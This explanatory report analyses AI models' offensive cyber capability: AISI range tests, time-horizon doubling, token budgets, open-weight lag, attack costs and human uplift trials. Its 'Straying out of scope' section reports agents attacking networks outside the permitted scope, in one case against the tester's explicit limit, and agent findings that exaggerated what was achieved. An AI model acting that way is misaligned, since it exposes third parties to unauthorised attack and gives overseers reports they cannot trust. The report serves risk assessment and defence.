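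OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. One criterion for that level is that a model, given only a high-level goal, can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from start to finish. AISI says its results support the rating for both Astra models.

### How much do the test conditions matter?

Some features of the test made success easier than it would be against a real company, and others held the models back. Different features can affect different conclusions.

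AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, and says the results do not reflect how they perform with safeguards on. The results therefore show what the models can do, which may differ from what the public version will do. That ability still matters if somebody gets around the safeguards or steals a model, or if another developer releases an equally capable one with weaker restrictions.

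OpenAI responded in a statement to The Guardian, as relayed by Thesis9, that AISI had tested a pre-launch version. OpenAI says it then released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards for higher-risk cybersecurity requests and additional vetting for anyone who wants broader access. Approved security professionals can use a version that refuses less but is still monitored.

#### The head start

Because of a setup mistake, the agents also started with more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login credentials, but AISI says they effectively began from "assumed compromise", as if an intruder already had a foothold.

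The result shows that the Astra models can take over a hardened network once somebody has given them a foothold, but not that they can get into one from the internet. This limit is less reassuring than it sounds, because an attacker can often buy a foothold or trick an employee into providing one.

AISI's mistake probably did not make the whole range easy. It removed an early obstacle, but the agents still had to defeat the protected services inside. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage, and it failed every time.

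In the next version of the range, AISI plans to run separate tests starting from outside the network and from an existing foothold inside it. This should show how much of the difficulty lies in getting in and how much in moving around afterwards.

#### An unusual company

Zero Energy is small and runs entirely on the company's own machines. Zorz reports that AISI considers such a network unusual today, because most organisations now rely on cloud services for logins, storage and security tools. Zero Energy also has no real users and none of the forgotten old systems that build up in most companies.

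It is hard to tell whether this makes the range easier or harder than a real network. A larger company is more confusing to explore, and an agent may waste time on machines that lead nowhere. But it also has more machines that someone forgot to update and more employees who store passwords insecurely. Since an intruder needs only one good route, the extra machines and employees at many companies probably help the attacker more than the defender.

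Two other conditions made the range easier to attack than a very careful company's network. AISI had to turn off one of Windows's built-in security features because it didn't work well on simulated computers. The systems also lacked recent security updates, since their software dated from before September 2026 and the tests of GPT-6.2 Astra took place in November. Neither condition is rare in practice, but the same attacks might not have worked on the best-protected networks.

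#### What held the models back

AISI describes its results as "a floor, not a ceiling". It expects that a better scaffold, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could improve them. It did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

This is right about the models' ability, since a model that solved the range in a basic setup can do at least that much. The phrase doesn't apply to success against real companies, because a better scaffold would raise the success rate on a real network but a competent security team would lower it. Zero Energy doesn't show which effect is larger.

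### What would active defenders change?

Zero Energy's security software worked automatically, but no security team investigated alerts and no person or AI system responded to the attack. This was the simulation's most important omission, because a defender on a well-run network who sees something suspicious can disconnect a machine, cancel a stolen password or cut off the intruder's access entirely.

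Defenders also make mistakes riskier. An agent on an unwatched network loses only time when a step fails, which is why retries help it so much. In the earlier example, the agent succeeds at each of 32 steps 80% of the time. With unlimited independent retries and nobody watching, it always finishes eventually. If each failed try carries a 10% chance that defenders notice and remove it, it finishes only 45% of the time. (The chance of getting through one step is then 0.8 ÷ (1 − 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.9756, and 0.9756³² ≈ 0.45.) If defenders catch half of the failed tries, it finishes about 2% of the time.

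These detection rates are only illustrations, and the calculation leaves a lot out. For example, successful steps can also set off alarms, and a careful agent may make fewer risky attempts when it knows someone could be watching. But the calculation shows why an agent that succeeds every time on an unwatched network might often fail when defenders are watching.

Experimenting is especially easy to detect. The Astra models learned about the protected services by trial and error, and many of their attempts must have failed. On a monitored network, an attacker might have to experiment on a private copy of the software and use only the finished method on the real target. That is possible for common software, but much harder when the weakness is a mistake unique to one company's setup.

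Available evidence suggests stealth is one of these models' weaker skills. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra was barely better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evading detection. Neither model had to stay hidden on Zero Energy, so AISI's result doesn't show whether training has since made GPT-6.2 Astra stealthier.

AISI has been moving towards more realistic defences. After the first Mythos Preview tests, it said it would build ranges with active monitoring, security software on individual machines and real-time responses to incidents. Zero Energy has the security software but no monitoring team or real-time responses. A useful next test would run the same model on the same network with and without defenders. It should record when the defenders first noticed the attack and whether they stopped it, because an intruder may copy the data before being thrown out.

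GPT-6.2 Astra's median run of 15.4 hours would usually overlap with a working day, giving a security team several hours to notice it, but its fastest run would fit into one night. A large bank may have analysts on duty then, but a wholesaler with eighty employees almost certainly doesn't, so a test without defenders is fairly realistic for such a company. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) says that progress in the most advanced models changes the risk calculation for all organisations.

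## How fast is the measured ability growing, and what does an attempt cost?

Seven months after a model first completed The Last Ones, GPT-6.2 Astra broke through Zero Energy on every attempt. AISI calls this a rapid advance, but it is hard to calculate a rate of progress from such results because testers replace a test once models get good at it. Several groups therefore sort tasks by how long a human expert takes to complete them, which puts easy and hard tasks on one scale.

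### How a time horizon works

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, where length is the time an expert would need. METR, a research non-profit, uses this measure for software engineering, and others have applied it to hacking.

Testers first need a time for each task. AISI has a suite of short, self-contained hacking tasks. It timed human experts on over a third of them and used experts' estimates for the rest. Models then attempt every task, and the testers fit a curve to the results. A common choice is the logistic curve, in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

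p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time an expert takes, h is the 50% horizon (the task length at which the chance of success is 50%), and b sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is always shorter than the 50% horizon. If b is 1 and the 50% horizon is two hours, the 80% horizon is 30 minutes, because 1 / (1 + 0.5/2) = 0.8.

AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. This means that the model would succeed four times in five at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if they resemble the tasks in the suite. The 16 minutes is the expert's working time, not the model's. Human time is only a rough guide to how hard a task is for a model, since models fail at some tasks that experts finish quickly, and easily complete others that experts find hard.

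### How fast the horizon has doubled

According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the 50% horizon of the best models rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. In November 2025, AISI put the doubling time at about eight months. In February 2026, it estimated that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared.

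A horizon that doubles every eight months grows by a factor of 2.8 in a year (2^(12/8)), and one that doubles every 4.7 months grows by a factor of 5.9 (2^(12/4.7)). After two years the factors are 8 and 34.

Progress didn't suddenly speed up between November and February, though. The second estimate starts later and so leaves out the slower growth of 2023. A separate study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm that tested ten security professionals, shows the same pattern. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* gives its results for two periods:

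| Estimate | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Lyptus Research, hacking | Since 2019 | 9.8 months |
| AISI, hacking | Early 2023 to mid-2025 | About 8 months |
| Lyptus Research, hacking | Since 2024 | 5.7 months |
| AISI, hacking | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months |
| METR's software tasks, as analysed by AISI | Since late 2024 | 4.2 months |

Estimates of growth differ much less between studies than estimates of the horizons. Peters (2025), in *Extending cyber task horizons*, reports a June 2025 estimate of about five months for the doubling time, close to later estimates. But Peters put the 50% horizon of the best models at six minutes, while AISI put it at over an hour. Peters gave each model only one attempt and used different tasks, so horizons can't be compared across the studies.

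Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, did substantially better than either of AISI's trends predicted. In May, AISI couldn't tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

Other evidence points to a jump. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

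The index mostly measures how well models write exploits. Epoch AI is less sure that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at finding vulnerabilities. At 21 notable organisations, reports of serious vulnerabilities were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just committed up to $100 million in model credits to the search, so more spending could explain much of the increase. In curl, heavily audited software that AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

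### Why near-perfect scores make the measure unreliable

To estimate a horizon, testers need tasks that the model sometimes fails. AISI's suite had only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six in every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. With so few failures, a horizon of 20 hours and one of 200 hours may fit the results almost equally well.

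Six tasks are also too few to show that a model is reliable. A model that could solve only 61% of all possible eight-hour hacking tasks would still solve every task in a random set of six about one time in twenty (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05). AISI also has few human timings for these tasks, so their true lengths are uncertain.

The estimate of growth before Mythos Preview is more robust. AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out. But this check can't detect a problem with the tasks, because every model attempted the same ones.

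AISI measured these horizons with a low limit of 2.5 million tokens per task so that it could compare old and new models on equal terms. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon for them. The published horizons therefore considerably understate what those models can do with more tokens.

### What a larger token budget buys

Until late 2025, testers had little reason to pay for long attempts, because models lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from mistakes. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with Irregular, reports that models released from November 2025 made good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than the usual ones.

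In AISI's tests, each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, or 5.4 points per doubling. If the pattern continued, a 50% success rate would take about 650 million tokens. A low token limit can therefore badly understate a model's ability, but each further gain of the same size takes more tokens than the last.

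A token cap limits agents most on long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the fewest tokens any agent needed for a task with the time an expert would take. Across 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks, a one-minute task took thousands of tokens and an hour-long task took millions. Work that takes a person a week would take billions. No model completed the 20-hour attack in The Last Ones with a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

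The token cap therefore has a large effect on the horizon. One recent model's 80% horizon rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about four hours with 50 million. For the most capable models, AISI estimates that the same change raises the horizon from roughly two hours to 14. The 14-hour estimate is longer than any task AISI had in May, so it probably depends on extending the curve beyond the data. The two-hour estimate is hard to reconcile with Mythos Preview's perfect record on the long tasks under the 2.5-million-token cap, and presumably reflects the fitted trend rather than the best model.

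The cap changes the apparent speed of progress too, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. Applied to a doubling time of 4.7 months, that would shorten it to about 2.9 months. (This is only an illustration, since AISI's two estimates cover different periods.)

Even 50 million tokens may not be enough to show a model's full ability. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, all ten models tested on short hacking tasks were still improving at that limit, though the study counted a gain of as little as one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens as improvement. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. Of the other two, Sonnet 4.5, the oldest model, stalled early in the attack, and the newer checkpoint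 of Mythos Preview levelled off near the end, so more tokens alone might not have helped Mythos Preview much.

Extra tokens don't help with everything. On a set of difficult medical questions, raising the token budget from 16,000 to 10 million added only 0.3 points. Hacking suits long attempts because an agent can test an exploit, see that it failed and try again. Models in the hacking tests also received feedback on whether they had succeeded, which may have raised their scores. This is fairly realistic, since an intruder can usually tell whether a break-in worked.

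### How far behind are open-weight models?

The best models on these tests have all been closed, meaning people can use them only through a service the developer controls. An open-weight model can't be withdrawn after release, and users can remove its safeguards. The lag between closed and open-weight models therefore gives defenders some idea of how long they have to prepare.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) measures the lag by matching an open-weight model to a closed model with similar results and counting the months between their releases. On 70 short tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On The Last Ones, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released the previous November. These results put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for most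 of 2025.

AISI treats the longer figure as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks. The true lag could also be slightly shorter, because AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models. However, GLM-5.2 was catching up with models from before the April jump, and in July nobody knew whether open-weight models would make the same jump.

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out that month. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes joint tests by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the most capable American models averaged 28.5. K3's average was close to Opus 4.6's 16 steps, which suggests a lag of about five months.

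K3 also completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, only three months after Mythos Preview first did so. The best American models completed it in six or seven of ten. K3 was further behind at writing exploits. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). All of K3's score was partial credit, because it didn't produce a complete exploit for any of the 41 flaws. The leading American models produced complete exploits for 20 on average. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so refusals had little effect on the comparison.

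Moonshot's next model has mostly settled July's open question of whether open-weight models would make the jump. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on three new ranges with stronger security than The Last Ones. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, and Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November, a lag of four or five months. AISI concludes that the gap "has broadly held", so open-weight models made the jump about as quickly as the earlier lag implied.

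### What an attempt costs

Attempts at short hacking tasks are cheap. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 per attempt on average and always less than $60. Irregular's attempts cost from under $1 on easy challenges to nearly $100 on a few hard ones.

Attacks on whole networks cost more, and prices vary enormously between models. AISI compared each open-weight model with the closed one that had similar results on short tasks. The last column covers only tasks that both models solved every time:

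| Models compared | 100-million-token attempt at The Last Ones | Average cost per short task |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 | $46 and $85 | $6.12 and $15.17 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 | $1.19 and $85 | $0.28 and $12.50 |

These amounts use the developers' advertised prices. AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so actual costs may differ.

DeepSeek V4-Pro's attempt at The Last Ones cost about one seventieth as much as Opus 4.5's, but got less far than the older Sonnet 4.5. Neither open-weight model in the table completed the attack, and Opus 4.6 didn't either. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the much harder Zero Energy cost $168, about twice as much as an attempt with Opus, and every completed run succeeded.

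Irregular proposed a better measure, cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. With 2 million tokens per attempt and a 5% success rate, AISI's hypothetical model uses 40 million tokens per success. With 50 million tokens per attempt and a 30% success rate, it could use as many as 167 million. An attacker would do better with many short attempts, but only on tasks that a short attempt can solve. About 8% of AISI's tasks needed more than 10 million tokens. On difficult tasks, AISI and Irregular found that the cost per success fell at first as budgets grew, then rose because models kept spending tokens on attempts that had already gone wrong.

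Cost may become a bigger obstacle as tasks get longer. At the prices in the table, a billion tokens would cost about $850 with Opus, $460 with GLM-5.2 and $12 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A week of expert work might require several billion tokens, which with Opus could cost about as much as the expert. A model as cheap as DeepSeek V4-Pro would cost very little by comparison, if it could do the same work.

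### Can these trends be extended?

The best reason to expect further growth is that different tasks and methods give similar growth rates. Since 2024, the estimated doubling time for hacking ability has been about five to six months, and software engineering ability has grown slightly faster. The April 2026 models were above the trend.

People who know the models well have also underestimated them. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it expected another company to take six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). GPT-5.5 had similar results on some of AISI's tests within a month, though Epoch AI later found that the version of Mythos Preview given to Anthropic's partners was clearly better at writing exploits. AISI expected Zero Energy to hold out "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin's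 *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026).

The estimates are also uncertain because they come from only a few leading models, and the tasks are now too easy for the best of them. AISI says its curve isn't a forecast. Newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite. Longer tasks also take more computing. According to AISI, a task that takes an expert twice as long requires about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. Horizons can keep doubling only if attackers spend more, models use fewer tokens or prices fall. Prices and efficiency have been improving, but they may not keep pace.

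A longer horizon might also help real attackers less than it seems to, because the tasks used to measure these trends have no defenders, and a longer real intrusion gives defenders more time to notice it.

Even if growth continues, small differences in the assumptions lead to very different dates for when models will reach an 80% horizon of 40 hours, a working week. AISI's own numbers give about seven months if we start from 14 hours with the larger budget and assume a doubling every 4.7 months. They give almost three years if we start from 2 hours with the smaller budget and assume a doubling every eight months.

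The open-weight lag may be a better basis for planning, because it doesn't require predicting how good the best models will become. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If the lag stays at four to seven months, an open-weight model with similar hacking ability should appear between January and April 2027. That forecast could easily be wrong, since only a few companies release such models and any of them could change its policy. But a defender who waits for firmer evidence may have little time left to prepare.

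## How much does AI add to what a person can do?

A model that can break into a network on its own may not make a particular person more dangerous. An experienced intruder may already be able to do the same work without it, and a beginner may not know how to use it. Measuring how much a model helps takes experiments with people, and the results go out of date quickly. In May 2026 RAND, an American research institute, reported little clear benefit from the chatbots of 2025. A month later, after trying newer agents on the same challenges, RAND concluded that novices could now carry out attacks that nearly everyone in its trial had failed to complete.

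### How a trial measures uplift

Uplift trials assign AI at random because people who choose to use it may be more skilled or more motivated, and might have done better anyway. Uplift is then the difference between the people with AI and the control group without it:

uplift = success rate with AI − success rate without AI

If 50% of the people with AI complete an attack and 32% of the control group do, the uplift is 18 percentage points.

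In a small trial, a gap of that size could easily be luck. With 40 people in each group, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 40 + 0.32 × 0.68 / 40) ≈ 0.11

or about 11 points. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, so it runs from roughly −3 to 39 points. Because the interval includes zero, the result is not statistically significant. That doesn't show that AI was useless. The true uplift could be zero or it could be 30 points, and the trial is too small to tell which.

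Only very large trials can reliably detect small effects. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true uplift of 5 points, researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group. Few studies are nearly that large. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 specialists about 16 studies of how language models affect human performance. The median study had 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000.

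The specialists also described problems that a larger sample wouldn't fix. Researchers can't recruit real criminals, so they use students or professionals, whose motives differ. Members of the control group can secretly use a chatbot, whereas patients in a drug trial usually can't get the new drug on their own. Participants also know whether they have AI, and may work differently because of what they expect from it.

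The AI may change during the study. One researcher planning a cybersecurity trial found that a model refused more requests after an update. People's skill at using AI also changes. Another specialist expected a complete newcomer to gain little from a model at first, but perhaps much more after six months of practice. A trial that accurately measures how well people use AI today can therefore be a poor guide to how well they will use it in two years, which is often what a developer needs to know when deciding whether to release a model.

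### RAND's trial of 2025 chatbots

AISI commissioned RAND to find out whether AI helps less skilled attackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) describes the resulting trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. The 157 participants included novices and people with more technical experience. They attempted challenges in network operations, taking over operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Half worked without AI, and the rest had access to models including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

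The main measure was whether participants completed each of three attack chains, in which one step leads to the next. The estimated gains from AI were mostly not statistically significant. On the easiest chain, the estimated gain was 18 points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI.

The harder chains are therefore little help in measuring uplift. If everyone fails, the measured uplift on completion is zero, even if the people with AI got much further before they failed. The gap between novices and technical participants on the easiest chain is also uncertain, because it is the difference between two noisy estimates and so is noisier than either. If each group had been as large as in the example above, the margin of error on the 13-point gap would be about 30 points.

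Aguirre and colleagues found that AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. They call this "onboarding" uplift and think AI gave novices some basic skills, the motivation to carry on, or both. This help could lead more people to attempt attacks even if it does little to improve their chances of completing one.

AI may also have made people faster. Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast, though neither result was statistically significant. These figures may understate the speedup, because AI may have enabled some weaker participants to finish, which would make the finishers with AI less skilled on average than those without it.

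### Why did the conclusion change?

RAND then ran the same challenges with Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that the agent solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Participants in the trial had eight hours. The researchers gave the agent simple instructions that required no real security knowledge, and stepped in only when a process stopped responding.

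The models were newer than those in the trial and ran commands themselves, whereas the trial's participants had used models as chatbots and carried out the advice by hand. RAND's comparison can't show how much each difference contributed. Separating their effects would require running the 2025 models as agents on the same challenges, or giving new volunteers Opus 4.6 as a chatbot.

Results from a university hacking contest suggest that using a chatbot was holding people back. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied 41 of the 95 players in a 24-hour capture-the-flag event with 17 newly written challenges. The players had an AI assistant that offered three Claude models, and the study also tested four autonomous agents on the same models. The best agent, using Sonnet 4.5, scored 4,900 of 7,700 points for under $100, which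 would have placed it second among the human teams. With Opus 4.1, which was also in RAND's trial, the same agent would have come fifth.

The chat logs help explain this. Most players had said they would work through problems together with the assistant, but they most often pasted in the whole challenge and asked for a solution. They typically ran a suggested command and returned the output within 23 seconds, and they rejected fewer than 1% of suggested commands. A person who works this way mostly relays commands and output between the model and the computer, and does it slowly, so an agent that runs its own commands can do better.

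The model still mattered, since the best agent's score fell from 4,900 to 1,100 when it ran on Haiku 3.5, a small and much older model. The agents also had up to three tries at each challenge, and the contest's puzzles were separate, unlike RAND's chains. So the change from chatbots to agents probably explains a good part of RAND's new result, but better models probably helped too.

RAND's second study didn't measure uplift, because no novices took part. Sperisen and colleagues infer that anyone who can install Claude Code could have got the same results. The inference is plausible. If almost no novice can complete a hard chain alone, and an agent completes it after a few plain instructions, the uplift for a novice who hands the agent the whole job approaches 100 percentage points. But the researchers knew that each challenge had a solution, and a novice might give up on a stalled run or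 misunderstand it.

One agent also saved time and money by using progress that a different model had left on a target. Its result may look slightly better than it would have on a clean target. This also suggests that a company that only partly repairs a hacked system makes the next intruder's job easier. The challenges had no defenders, so they show that novices can attack neglected systems more easily than before, but not that they can get past a security team.

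RAND's challenges were not especially hard by the standards of late 2026. Opus 4.6 never completed The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step range, and later models have broken through much better protected networks. An unskilled person can probably do more with AI now than in June, at least where safeguards don't prevent it.

### Experienced testers with an agent

In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent helps people who already know how to break into systems. They recruited 40 penetration testers, paired them by experience and by how much they had used language models, and randomly chose one member of each pair to have access to AI. Each participant had eight hours to attack an identical copy of a simulated company network, and had to break through its public-facing servers to reach three internal networks. Participants received one address and a list of the systems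 they were allowed to test.

Matching makes a small trial more precise, because chance might otherwise put most of the best testers in one group. Here each group had three testers with extensive experience, ten with sustained, six with established and one with limited experience.

The AI group used Claude Code running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an inexpensive Chinese model. Yu and colleagues chose the model partly because it rarely refused authorised security work. Participants earned 1 to 8 points for each weakness they found and demonstrated, depending on its severity.

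| Measure | With AI (20 people) | Without AI (20 people) | The agent alone (one run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 65.95 | 26.75 | 76 |
| Mean number of findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Reached internal machines | 13 | 3 | No |
| Tested systems outside the permitted scope | 15 | 2 | Yes |

The member with AI found more weaknesses and scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs. The result most relevant to an intrusion is reaching an internal machine, which 65% of the AI group did, compared with 15% of the control group, a difference of 50 percentage points. With 20 people per group, the margin of error is about 26 points either way, but even the low end, about 24 points, is a large effect.

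Testers with AI found weaknesses on more machines almost entirely because they got into the network more often. In both groups, testers who got in found weaknesses on about eight machines on average, while those who never got in found them on fewer than two. This comparison may understate how much AI helps after entry, because the three people who got in without it were probably among the best in their group.

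The highest individual score, 158, came from a tester in the control group, which worked without AI. The highest score in the AI group was 135. The control group also found 16 weaknesses that nobody with AI found, 11 of them rated high or critical. Twelve of the 13 AI users who reached the internal networks got in through the same web application. Two people without AI got in through the network's gateway, which no AI user managed to do. People who use the same model may all look in the same places, which could make their attacks easier to anticipate.

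#### What did the people contribute?

The agent alone scored more than the average tester who used it, but it never got past the public-facing servers. An attacker who wants a wholesaler's payroll has little use for 22 weaknesses on its website if none leads to the database. The agent kept working on one web application, while most of the successful testers got in through another.

The researchers take this as evidence that people and models together can get further than either alone, but it is only one unattended run. Among the human-AI pairs, 35% also failed to get inside, so an equally capable agent working alone would fail about one time in three. A dozen more unattended runs would have taken few resources and shown much more clearly whether the people were necessary.

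The logs give better evidence that people helped. They contain 1,131 human interventions, and in almost half, a person told the agent what to do next. In one run, the agent reported that it had exhausted its options. The tester told it to keep looking, and it later found a way in and reached the internal network. Another tester accepted a similar report and stopped. A third moved the agent from the application where the unattended run got stuck to the one that worked.

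Testers who intervened more often tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.70. This doesn't show that interventions raise scores, because an agent that is making progress also gives a person more to respond to. But of two testers who each used about 500 million tokens, one intervened 14 times and scored 12 points, while the other intervened 83 times and scored 135.

#### Straying out of scope

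Fifteen of the 20 AI users tested systems outside the permitted scope, compared with two of the 20 people without AI. The AI group made 505 such attempts and the control group made eight. Four AI users made 87% of their group's attempts. Even without those four and their matched partners, 11 of 16 AI users tested systems outside the scope, compared with two of 16 people in the control group.

Human oversight often failed to prevent this. In one run, the agent started testing an unauthorised network although the tester had explicitly limited it to authorised ones. In another, the agent suggested a network outside the scope, the tester selected it, and the agent treated the choice as permission. It carried on even after recognising that the network wasn't on the original list.

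An agent that strays into other networks is a serious problem for a legitimate tester, since attacking a system without the owner's permission may be illegal. A criminal has no permitted scope to respect but may still want to attack one company quietly, which is harder if the agent strays.

AI also created more work for reviewers, who rejected 25.5% of the AI group's reported findings, compared with about 19% of the control group's. Some reports exaggerated what the agent had achieved or named the wrong machine. These errors matter less to an intruder, who needs only one of the findings to be real.

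#### What practitioners say

Yu and colleagues also surveyed 167 people with penetration-testing experience, 159 of whom had used tools based on language models in the past year. More than half of those 159 relied mainly on general coding agents such as Claude Code, while only 8.8% relied mainly on chatbots. RAND's trial therefore tested a way of working that, a year later, was no longer the main one for most of these practitioners.

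Among users, 86.8% said the tools still needed some human intervention, and 85% of respondents would keep a person involved even if AI could do all the technical work. The most common reason was to control risks and keep the test within its limits, which is consistent with what happened in the trial. Of the people who hand the agent a whole goal, 43.3% named straying out of scope or past safety limits as one of their main problems, compared with 5.6% of those who use it for small pieces of help.

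The survey can't show how much AI helps, because respondents described their own experience and there was no comparison group. They also volunteered through security communities, where enthusiasts for new tools may be more common, and almost all the responses came from internet addresses in mainland China.

### A contest between self-selected teams

The largest comparison of hackers with and without AI comes from NeuroGrid, a 72-hour capture-the-flag contest that the security-training company Hack The Box ran in November 2025. The company's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* compares 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision with 958 human-only teams, all of which attempted at least one of the 36 challenges. About 73% of the AI teams solved at least one, compared with 46% of the human-only teams.

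Teams weren't randomly assigned to use AI, although Hack The Box calls this a controlled comparison. The teams that entered with agents had made the effort to set them up, so they may have been more skilled or more committed from the start. More than half of the human-only teams solved nothing, and some of them may have left after looking at one challenge. Without an earlier measure of each team's ability, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from AI.

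In Hack The Box's 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, 17 of the top 25 teams included an AI agent. The company acknowledges in *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* that this doesn't prove the agents caused the better results. Pogorelec (2026) points out in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* that the strongest teams were the ones that brought agents, while the teams that might have needed help mostly didn't.

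Self-selection probably makes AI look more useful than it is, but secret AI use would have the opposite effect, because a team counted as human-only could have asked a chatbot for help. *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) examined six years of data from Carnegie Mellon University's hacking competitions for learners. From 2023, participants solved challenges faster and their scores bunched together in ways that earlier variation doesn't explain. The paper links the change to AI. Contest organisers can no longer safely assume that a team without a registered agent worked without AI.

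#### Ratios and percentage points

Hack The Box's headline figure is that AI teams had 3.2 times the solve rate of human-only teams. The company divided the AI teams' solve rate on each challenge by the human-only teams' rate, then averaged the ratios. Hard challenges can have a large effect on this average. If 2% of AI teams and 0.5% of human-only teams solve a challenge, it counts as a fourfold advantage, the same as if 80% and 20% had solved it. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, the gap was much smaller, with overall solve rates of 27% for AI teams and 16% for human-only teams.

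AI's advantage can grow or shrink as challenges get harder, depending on how it is measured. On the very easy challenges, AI teams solved 42.6% and human-only teams solved 19.1%. On the easy ones, the figures were 20.1% and 5.9%. The ratio rose from 2.2 to 3.4, while the difference fell from 23.5 percentage points to 14.2. Hack The Box concludes that AI helps most on medium-difficulty challenges, where the average ratio was 3.89, but that ratio may partly reflect how few human-only teams solved them.

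The AI teams' advantage shrank among stronger teams, from 3.2 times for all teams to 1.69 times for the top 5%. Some shrinkage is unavoidable, because if the best human-only teams solve 60% of the challenges, no AI team can solve more than 1.67 times as many. The comparison at the top also rests on few teams, since 5% of 120 is only six. The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32, which isn't surprising given that there were eight times as many human-only teams.

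### Who gains most, novices or experts?

Reports on the NeuroGrid contest conflict. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reported that experienced teams gained from AI and less skilled teams did worse. In Hack The Box's own figures, AI teams had the largest advantage in solve rate when all teams were counted, including lower-ranked ones. Their speed advantage was largest among top teams, where they typically solved challenges about four times as fast as human-only teams.

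Even the effect on the average team's speed is unclear. Hack The Box reports that AI teams were about 1.4 times as fast as human teams overall, based on the median time on each challenge. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* says AI teams were slightly slower on average. Both could be true if a few AI teams took very long, which would raise the mean time but hardly change the median.

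This evidence doesn't show that AI hindered beginners. The lower-ranked teams did worse than the elite teams, as one would expect, but no randomised comparison suggests that they would have done better without AI. Hack The Box worries that junior staff may complete tasks they don't understand and can't check, which is a good reason for employers to train them properly. But this weakness does little to protect victims of an attack, because an exploit can work even if the attacker doesn't understand it.

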